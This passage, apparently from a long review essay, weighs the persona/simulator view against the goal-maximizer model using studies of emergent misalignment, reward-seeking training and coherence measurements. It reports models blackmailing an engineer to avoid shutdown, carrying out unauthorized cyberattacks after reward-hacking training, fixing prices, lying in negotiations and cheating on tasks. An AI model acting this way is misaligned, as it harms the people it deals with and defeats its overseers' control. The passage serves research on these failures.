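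Turner made at least one mistake by reasoning from humans to AI. People come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, so he assumed that an AI's values would also form before it could think about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has withdrawn the argument and now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022.

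## Evidence from language-model training: the simulator view

Unlike the mouse in the maze experiments, which learned everything from reward, a language model learns from text first. By the time developers start rewarding it, it can already imitate a wide range of writers. Proponents of the simulator view think this imitation explains most of what the model does later, and that any goals people see in it belong to the characters it produces.

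### Predicting text by imitating people

In the first stage of training, known as pre-training, a network processes a vast collection of books, web pages, code and forum discussions. At each point it gives every possible next word a probability. (The units are really tokens, which are often parts of words.) Training then adjusts the network to reduce its loss:

loss = −log₂(probability given to the word that actually came next)

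A network that gave the right word a 50% chance loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a 25% chance loses 2.

Inferring who is writing lowers a language model's loss. Suppose half the reviews of a film come from fans, who call it "brilliant" nine times out of ten and "dull" the rest of the time, and half come from detractors, who do the reverse. A network that ignores the reviewer does best by giving each word a 50% probability, for an average loss of 1 bit. A network that can distinguish the two groups from earlier sentences can give the likelier word 90%, which reduces the average loss to 0.47 bits, and having its own opinion of the film would not reduce it further.

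Predicting a story also requires keeping track of what the characters know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the network behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it had only been pretrained. In the story it was given, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. The network continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference.

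Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), an essay for the alignment company Conjecture, the pseudonymous janus argued that these categories don't fit GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. GPT doesn't seem to pursue any goal overall, but a suitable prompt can make it behave in a goal-directed way. Janus therefore distinguished the simulator (the network) from the simulacra (the characters and processes it produces).

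Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots similarly in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that a chatbot plays a character that can appear to have beliefs and goals, but that it is a mistake to attribute either to the chatbot itself. On their account, users who trick a chatbot into making threats are getting it to play a different character, not uncovering its true self.

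If this is right, it is a mistake to attribute a goal to the network itself, as the maximizer model does, rather than to the character the network produces. A character might have one stable goal, but only while the network keeps producing that character.

### One character among many

A network that only continues text makes an awkward assistant, so developers add a second stage, post-training. They format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. This combines fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many the network can already produce.

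This would explain some behaviour that developers had no reason to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The network apparently drew on the characters in its training text, most of whom are human.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence from inside the networks. It identified a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, when it is associated with helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model in the opposite direction makes it stop identifying as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can push it that way unintentionally.

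But post-trained models aren't pure predictors. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a simple problem about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. When the model had to continue the user's message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The same network before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly even odds over many versions of this test. Either the network has acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences affect what the network writes even when it is writing as the user.

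Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an AI assistant's goals are. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", from horror fiction) that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. This view is closest to the maximizer model. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system, with no goals beyond those of the characters it runs.

Between these extremes, post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies, so understanding the characters' motives wouldn't reveal the deception.

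### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

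In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and personal finance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Some of its written reasoning then referred to playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

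To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, or features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then narrowed these to the 10 with the strongest influence on misalignment. Boosting one of them, the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In pre-training text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

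The persona account predicts this spread. On that account, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written it. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. The table gives the probability that the Assistant is each of three kinds of programmer, before training and after Bayesian updating on flawed replies:

| | Before training | Share of replies with a flaw | After one flawed reply | After five |
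|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 94.9% | 1% | 47% | 0% |
| Careless programmer | 5% | 20% | 49% | 5% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 80% | 4% | 95% |

Someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the Assistant's answers get worse on other subjects. But if the user asks for insecure code, a careful expert would write it as readily as a saboteur, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice. Developers therefore keep the misalignment from spreading by training on the same flawed code with prompts that request it, a technique known as inoculation prompting.

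The table simplifies real training. Its calculation would put the saboteur's probability at practically 100% after 6,000 flawed replies, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o still answered most questions harmlessly. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

A goal-based account would start from what the training rewarded. If the model had learned to value insecure code, it should sabotage programs and answer other questions as before. A general goal of harming people would explain why the harmful behavior spread beyond code, but a competent agent with that goal would have good reason to hide it, and these models often say openly that they want to harm people or take over the world. A defender of the maximizer model could reply that the models aren't yet capable enough to scheme well.

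A related experiment is harder to explain with goals. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states. Most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, but it is hard to think of a goal that would connect bird names to the number of states.

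Critics suspect that the persona account explains the results only in hindsight. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter argued that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so if the models had stayed harmless, people would have said that the persona account predicted that too. A co-author replied that the training data don't look like carelessness, because the model fills in only a few lines each time and those lines always contain a vulnerability. The co-author estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file without being asked to. The table suggests that both have a point, since a single flawed reply indicates carelessness but a long run of them indicates sabotage. The critic conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions registered in advance.

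### What the follow-ups found

Later experiments mostly support the idea that the bad characters come from pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Boosting a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

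However, the misaligned models don't all share one character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the same model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a villain might, while others that behaved harmfully identified as aligned AI systems. An account that can add a new character for every result doesn't predict much, even if the second group could be described as hypocrites or as people who don't realize how bad their advice is.

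The method of fine-tuning also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. When they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with a low-rank method, which restricts how the network can change, the training activated a misaligned persona. Training all the parameters on the same data didn't. In another low-rank experiment, removing the persona's direction from the network's activity throughout training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The persona therefore caused much of the misalignment in that experiment. However, the persona account doesn't explain why one training method should activate the persona and another shouldn't.

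*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines a different explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its other characters' questionnaire answers. If the Assistant still became villainous, the change wouldn't depend on such damage.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon itself. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, and a few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in reply length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Narrow training can clearly cause broad misbehaviour, but it is less certain that the model acquires a stable new character.

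### Characters with goals of their own

Even if the simulator view is correct, it doesn't make AI safe. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged that once a chatbot can send email or use the web, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who acts for itself becomes "a little moot". In a simulated business that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Its victims would have lost the same money whether the goal belonged to the network or to a character.

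A character simulated by a language model can also be a maximizer. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The network evidently represented the Assistant as an AI and drew the goal from well-known stories about AIs.

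Alignment researchers who wrote about maximizers put that character into the training data. A language model that acts like a paperclip maximizer is therefore poor evidence that intelligence leads to maximizing. If self-selection into the field influenced which stories these researchers told, it may have influenced how AI systems behave as well as what researchers believe about them.

Another objection is that prediction might not stay passive. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a feedback loop in which a model explains a formula well, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Training then strengthens whatever computations made the world's text more like their own output, even though it rewards only prediction. The loop needs many rounds of training and no central goal, so it is quite different from a goal-maximizer.

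*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that Claude currently behaves in a fairly human way, but argues that it won't become superintelligent the way a human would, so its values will end up different from those a human would have.

### When training rewards outcomes

Reinforcement learning on completed tasks may give models goals that no character in the training text had. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in principle, because networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone. They expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings, flippers and arms. But they think this tendency could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes expects future AI that depends less on imitation to be ruthless.

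Reinforcement learning could also keep the Assistant but change it beyond recognition. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter defended the AI 2027 scenario, in which agency training gradually changes the meaning of "honest" until it no longer interferes with finishing tasks. In that scenario, useful subgoals such as gathering resources also become goals in themselves. The commenter thought the distinction between the network and the Assistant would break down under this much training.

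*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that reinforcement learning already does more than choose between characters, because under enough pressure a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before alignment training, reasoned at great length about what a task was really testing, especially when the task involved reward.

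The most direct evidence that reward can override a persona comes from Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. The trained model seemed to pursue reward for its own sake and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, which the starting version had never done. Turner had doubted that reinforcement learning would produce this kind of agent. Because the researchers chose tasks that rewarded cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, but they warn that cheating is very hard to eliminate from large training runs.

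Other experiments suggest that the persona can survive reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models fell back on how AIs behave in stories, because the situation was unfamiliar and their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Rewards weren't the main cause. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

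They then trained models on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the model continued to improve. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

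OpenAI researchers produced something like the reverse of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a mostly ordinary reinforcement-learning run. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without this data. Training on good behaviour only in health conversations also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. The model was harder to corrupt with harmful prompts. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not have come from the training on traits.

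*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained on automatically checkable rewards, such as correct answers to maths problems, are less affected by prompts that assign them a persona. This could mean that the Assistant persona has become more firmly established or that the models rely less on playing characters.

These results suggest that the Assistant persona holds up well when rewards favour the behaviour it already has, and much less well when they favour something else. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account remained no worse a guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they did not measure this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, propose a way to measure part of it. For example, one could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders prefer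 short answers and another on documents saying they prefer long ones. A reward seeker would write answers of whichever length it believed graders preferred, while a model that aimed only to help the user would have less reason to change.

### Evidence or newcomers?

Many people who joined the field after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 first encountered AI as a polite conversational assistant. They might naturally think of AI as a character with a personality, just as people who started with AIXI might naturally think of it as a maximizer. The simulator view's growing popularity could then be another case of selection at entry.

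*Simulators* came out almost three months before ChatGPT, so the view didn't begin with those newcomers. Some established researchers also changed their minds because of evidence. In the LessWrong discussion, the author who defended the persona account said that emergent misalignment had moved them and many other observers toward a view they had previously doubted. The critic replied that the opposite result might have moved them just as far. This testimony also comes only from people who were persuaded.

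Institutions also appear to reinforce this view. One commenter said that keeping up with thinking in the circles around janus mostly requires talking to people in person. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, calls persona selection an influential idea and describes using reinforcement learning to strengthen the model's identity as a helpful assistant. Such training makes models fit the persona account better, so researchers who study them later will find more support for it, even if other training methods would have produced something quite different.

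Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers' views by when they entered the field and what kind of AI they used first. Suppose the field had 100 researchers in 2022 and 20 held the simulator view. Suppose it now has 400, including the original 100, and 240 hold the view. If only 20 of the original 100 hold it now, newcomers account for the entire increase. If 60 do, the view has spread as much among veterans as in the field as a whole, and newcomers' first impressions can't fully explain the increase. Knowing when the veterans changed their minds would help show why. A cluster of changes soon after the emergent misalignment results would suggest that the evidence persuaded them, while changes that followed a new job or funder would suggest social pressure.

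Even if newcomers accounted for the whole increase, they might be judging the same evidence without an earlier commitment to maximizers. To check this, researchers could ask veterans and newcomers to predict the results of a dozen fine-tuning experiments that nobody has run yet. The persona and goal accounts should imply different results for some of these experiments, such as training a model to cheat at a game that only children play. Under the persona account, the model might start to sound childish elsewhere, while a model that had learned to value winning should cheat at other games but otherwise sound the same. If newcomers expect a change of character even in the experiments where none occurs, their first experience of AI is probably influencing their judgement. If their predictions are more accurate than the veterans', starting with chatbots may have taught them something true about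 language models.

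## Measurements of how coherent language models are

Bales predicts that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI somewhat closer to maximizing expected utility. Researchers can partly test this on language models, because the models differ widely in ability. Researchers have measured how well a model's choices fit a single ranking, how much its mistakes vary when it repeats a task, and how fully it uses its abilities on a goal someone gives it. More capable models look more coherent on the first measure, but there is no such clear trend on the other two.

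### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, they would prefer. The models could answer only with a letter. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes because models sometimes favour one letter.

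They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They assumed that an outcome's utility to the model varies around an average from one answer to the next, following a bell curve:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((average utility of x − average utility of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ turns a gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

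Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time, and a parrot over $10 84% of the time. For simplicity, let every outcome have a variance of 0.5, so that the square root of any two outcomes' summed variances is 1. The kayak's utility must then be one unit above the parrot's, and the parrot's one unit above that of $10, for example 2, 1 and 0. These utilities predict that the model will choose the kayak over $10 98% of the time. If it does, one utility function explains all three results. If it instead chooses $10 over the kayak 84% of the time, its preferences are circular, and the best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

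A good fit is hard to get by accident when the list of outcomes is long. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers could adjust only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome.

The fit improved steadily with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples were circular, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also assigned gambles values closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

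These results are good evidence that more capable models give more coherent answers. But the simulator view predicts this too, since a larger network should be better at keeping a character's opinions consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models agree more with one another about what is valuable, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps.

The content of the models' preferences only partly supports instrumental convergence. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which their own values would be reversed, as one would expect of agents that protect their goals. But they were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with size.

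### Rewording the questions

The fitted utilities implied some disturbing exchange rates. GPT-4o's, for instance, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the question format had produced this result, because it didn't let the model answer that the lives were equally valuable.

Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they didn't repeat the original calculation exactly, but their own results still depended heavily on the scale.

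They also gave opinion-survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's wording, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another test, models rated pairs of cover letters that had the same content but different cultural tones. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their scores for some tones.

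Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such problems and found few. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed. These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, who looked at closer comparisons and changed the available answers as well as the wording. A ranking that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike will correlate well across versions of the questions as long as the large differences survive, even if many close comparisons flip.

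A model, like a person, may say it has no preference but still lean consistently one way when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter, so each option averages 50% when the order is swapped. But neither forcing a choice nor letting the model say it has no preference distinguishes indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option would work here with an extra life instead. The finding that larger models are more decisive also doesn't show that their preferences are more complete, because an agent that is indifferent between everything satisfies the completeness axiom.

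### Results from 2026 models

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and made them carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models again had circular preferences less often, and their preferences were stronger. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, so the researchers corrected for this when estimating preferences.

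Most of these preferences were about the models' own activities. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like alphabetizing, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Consistent preferences like these needn't involve any goal in the outside world, as Shah pointed out about coherent agents in general.

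A stricter test is whether a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) used questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with narrow fine-tuning often took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety and their own inner workings. This adds to the doubt about whether narrow training on bad behaviour gives a model a stable new character.

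How coherent a model looks also depends on how much inconsistency a test allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) describes two standards for whether a model's choices follow one order. The looser standard requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option in each pair at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. A model might choose honesty over loyalty, loyalty over fairness, and honesty over fairness, each 60% of the time. It would meet the looser standard but not the stricter one. If asked each question once, it would give circular answers 24% of the time, almost as often as if it guessed at random.

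### The hot mess theory

The maximizer model suggests that a superintelligent machine would pursue its goal more single-mindedly than any person. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet constantly sabotage their own plans.

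To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five participants ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour.

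Participants tended to rank more intelligent entities as less coherent, whether they were ranking living creatures, organizations or machine-learning models. They also considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

These judgments show what a small group of similar people thought about the entities, and are weak evidence of how the entities behave. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that people may judge a clever animal incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing. For example, a crow could seem more erratic than a sea anemone even if the two were equally coherent.

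The survey suggests that the intuition behind the maximizer model isn't universal, since these scientists didn't associate intelligence with pursuing a single goal. The self-selection hypothesis would gain some support if alignment researchers ranked the same list and saw coherence rising with intelligence. Even then, the ranking would cover only entities that already exist. A defender of the model could agree that a person is less coherent than an anemone and still expect, as Omohundro did, that a superintelligence would repair its own inconsistencies. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that this might happen and recommended watching for the point where coherence and intelligence start to rise together.

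### Consistent and random errors

Anthropic describes its follow-up research as taking the hypothesis from survey data to measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models repeat each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part, which remains when one averages the attempts. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

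For example, suppose two models write the same program many times, and each version has to pass four tests. Model A always fails only the fourth test, while Model B fails one random test each time. For each test, the squared bias is the square of the failure rate, and the variance is the pass rate times the failure rate. The table shows the averages of squared bias and variance over all four tests.

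| | Pass rate on each test | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Model B | 75% on all four | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |

The models err equally often, but only Model A makes the same error every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* focuses on the quantity in the last column, which its conference version calls incoherence and a later version calls error-incoherence.

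Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included answering science questions, repairing real software and answering questions about how an AI would respond to threats such as being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, which they picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

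Their clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-average length were much less consistent in their errors, although they were about as accurate. However, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the share of error from variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is having trouble, and not the cause of its inconsistency.

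As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions stayed as random or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more random on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

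*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, argues that the experiments don't support this forecast. In most of them, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones, and the bias of the smallest networks came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong goal. The critique's main objection is to measuring incoherence as a ratio, the share of error due to variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. The example of the four tests has the same problem. On a single test, the share due to variance always equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99%.

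One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether errors are consistent across attempts. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

Another limitation is that the tasks had clear right answers, which the researchers believed training had rewarded. The models were therefore unlikely to make the consistent errors that a wrong goal would cause. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could account for most of the error where training rewards the wrong thing, as it did when Anthropic deliberately trained a reward seeker.

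Random errors are also easier to remove than a wrong goal. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten answers would leave a tenth of it. An agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, but it could draft ten plans before carrying one out. If developers build this into AI agents, the agents' actions could become much more consistent even if single attempts stay erratic.

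A commenter on the critique distinguished two meanings of coherence. The first is that an agent's parts work together about as well as they could. Google is probably less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees. The second is that an agent can combine many steps toward a result, which Google now does far better. Sohl-Dickstein had made a similar point with a rough formula in which an agent's effectiveness is its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows tenfold while the fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective, so a less coherent agent could be more dangerous than a weaker, more coherent one.

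### Effort toward a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal. Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, was one of the researchers. Their method avoids that problem by fixing the goal in advance:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model is capable of − random result)

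In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so a good estimate took several measurements. To test a model's ability, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block as its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always estimated heights that well.

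Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17.4 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.8 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) ÷ (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They excluded models with extended reasoning because those models repeatedly made up the results of their own actions. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. All eight measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once.

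The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four different block tasks, so it may be a fairly general trait. Goal-directedness was also distinct from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

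This test measures how diligently a model pursues a goal someone else gave it, so an obedient tool with no goals of its own could get a perfect score, and a maximizer that secretly had a different goal might get a low one. Everitt and colleagues also note that training may have taught models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour on a grid and looks for information about the goal inside its network. Looking inside the network helps because an agent that lacks skill can behave the same way as one that isn't pursuing the goal. Irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, but it still performed well after changes that left the task equally difficult.

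### Why the measures disagree

A single model could get very different results on these evaluations. Suppose it nearly always prefers saving a life to receiving a kayak, fails a different unit test each time it writes the same program, and measures each block only once. It would rate as coherent on Mazeika and colleagues' evaluation, incoherent on Hägele and colleagues', and only partly goal-directed on Everitt and colleagues'.

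The researchers disagree partly because they treat randomness differently. A model that picks the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time fits a utility function perfectly, because the other 16% counts as ordinary variation. Hägele and colleagues would count the same kind of variation as incoherence. The tasks also differ in length. Choosing a letter takes one step, while repairing software can take dozens, and small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

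The measures also use different standards. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's choices with its other choices, while the other two teams compared a model's results with a target they had set. A model can therefore rank outcomes very consistently and still put little effort into a task, if nothing connects the ranking to the effort.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for that connection in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these correctly predicted 94% of choices not used in the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

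An agent that cared about these outcomes should have worked harder for the ones it preferred. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred their work 77% of the time, so the models could have done better. The models also responded to the sponsor. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only about 40% of the time.

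These results count against reading a fitted utility function as a goal that drives everything a model does. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, and they cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, though the harmful causes still affected their work. The pattern resembles what shard theorists would expect, which is that a preference influences some decisions and not others. A defender of the maximizer model can answer that these models are still too weak to connect a distant reward with the quality of an essay. If so, writing quality should differ more between preferred and unpreferred outcomes when researchers repeat the experiment on more capable models.

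## Behaviour of AI agents in staged tests and in use: the case from machine-learning empiricists

Machine-learning empiricists think the best guide to future AI is how trained systems behave when people use them. Most of the time, these systems do roughly what their developers trained them to do. Empiricists conclude that little evidence supports the maximizer model and that its defenders can explain away any evidence against it. Defenders can point to AI agents that have blackmailed people, cheated on their tasks and secretly sabotaged experiments, although mostly in situations that researchers invented.

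### Can the model fail a test?

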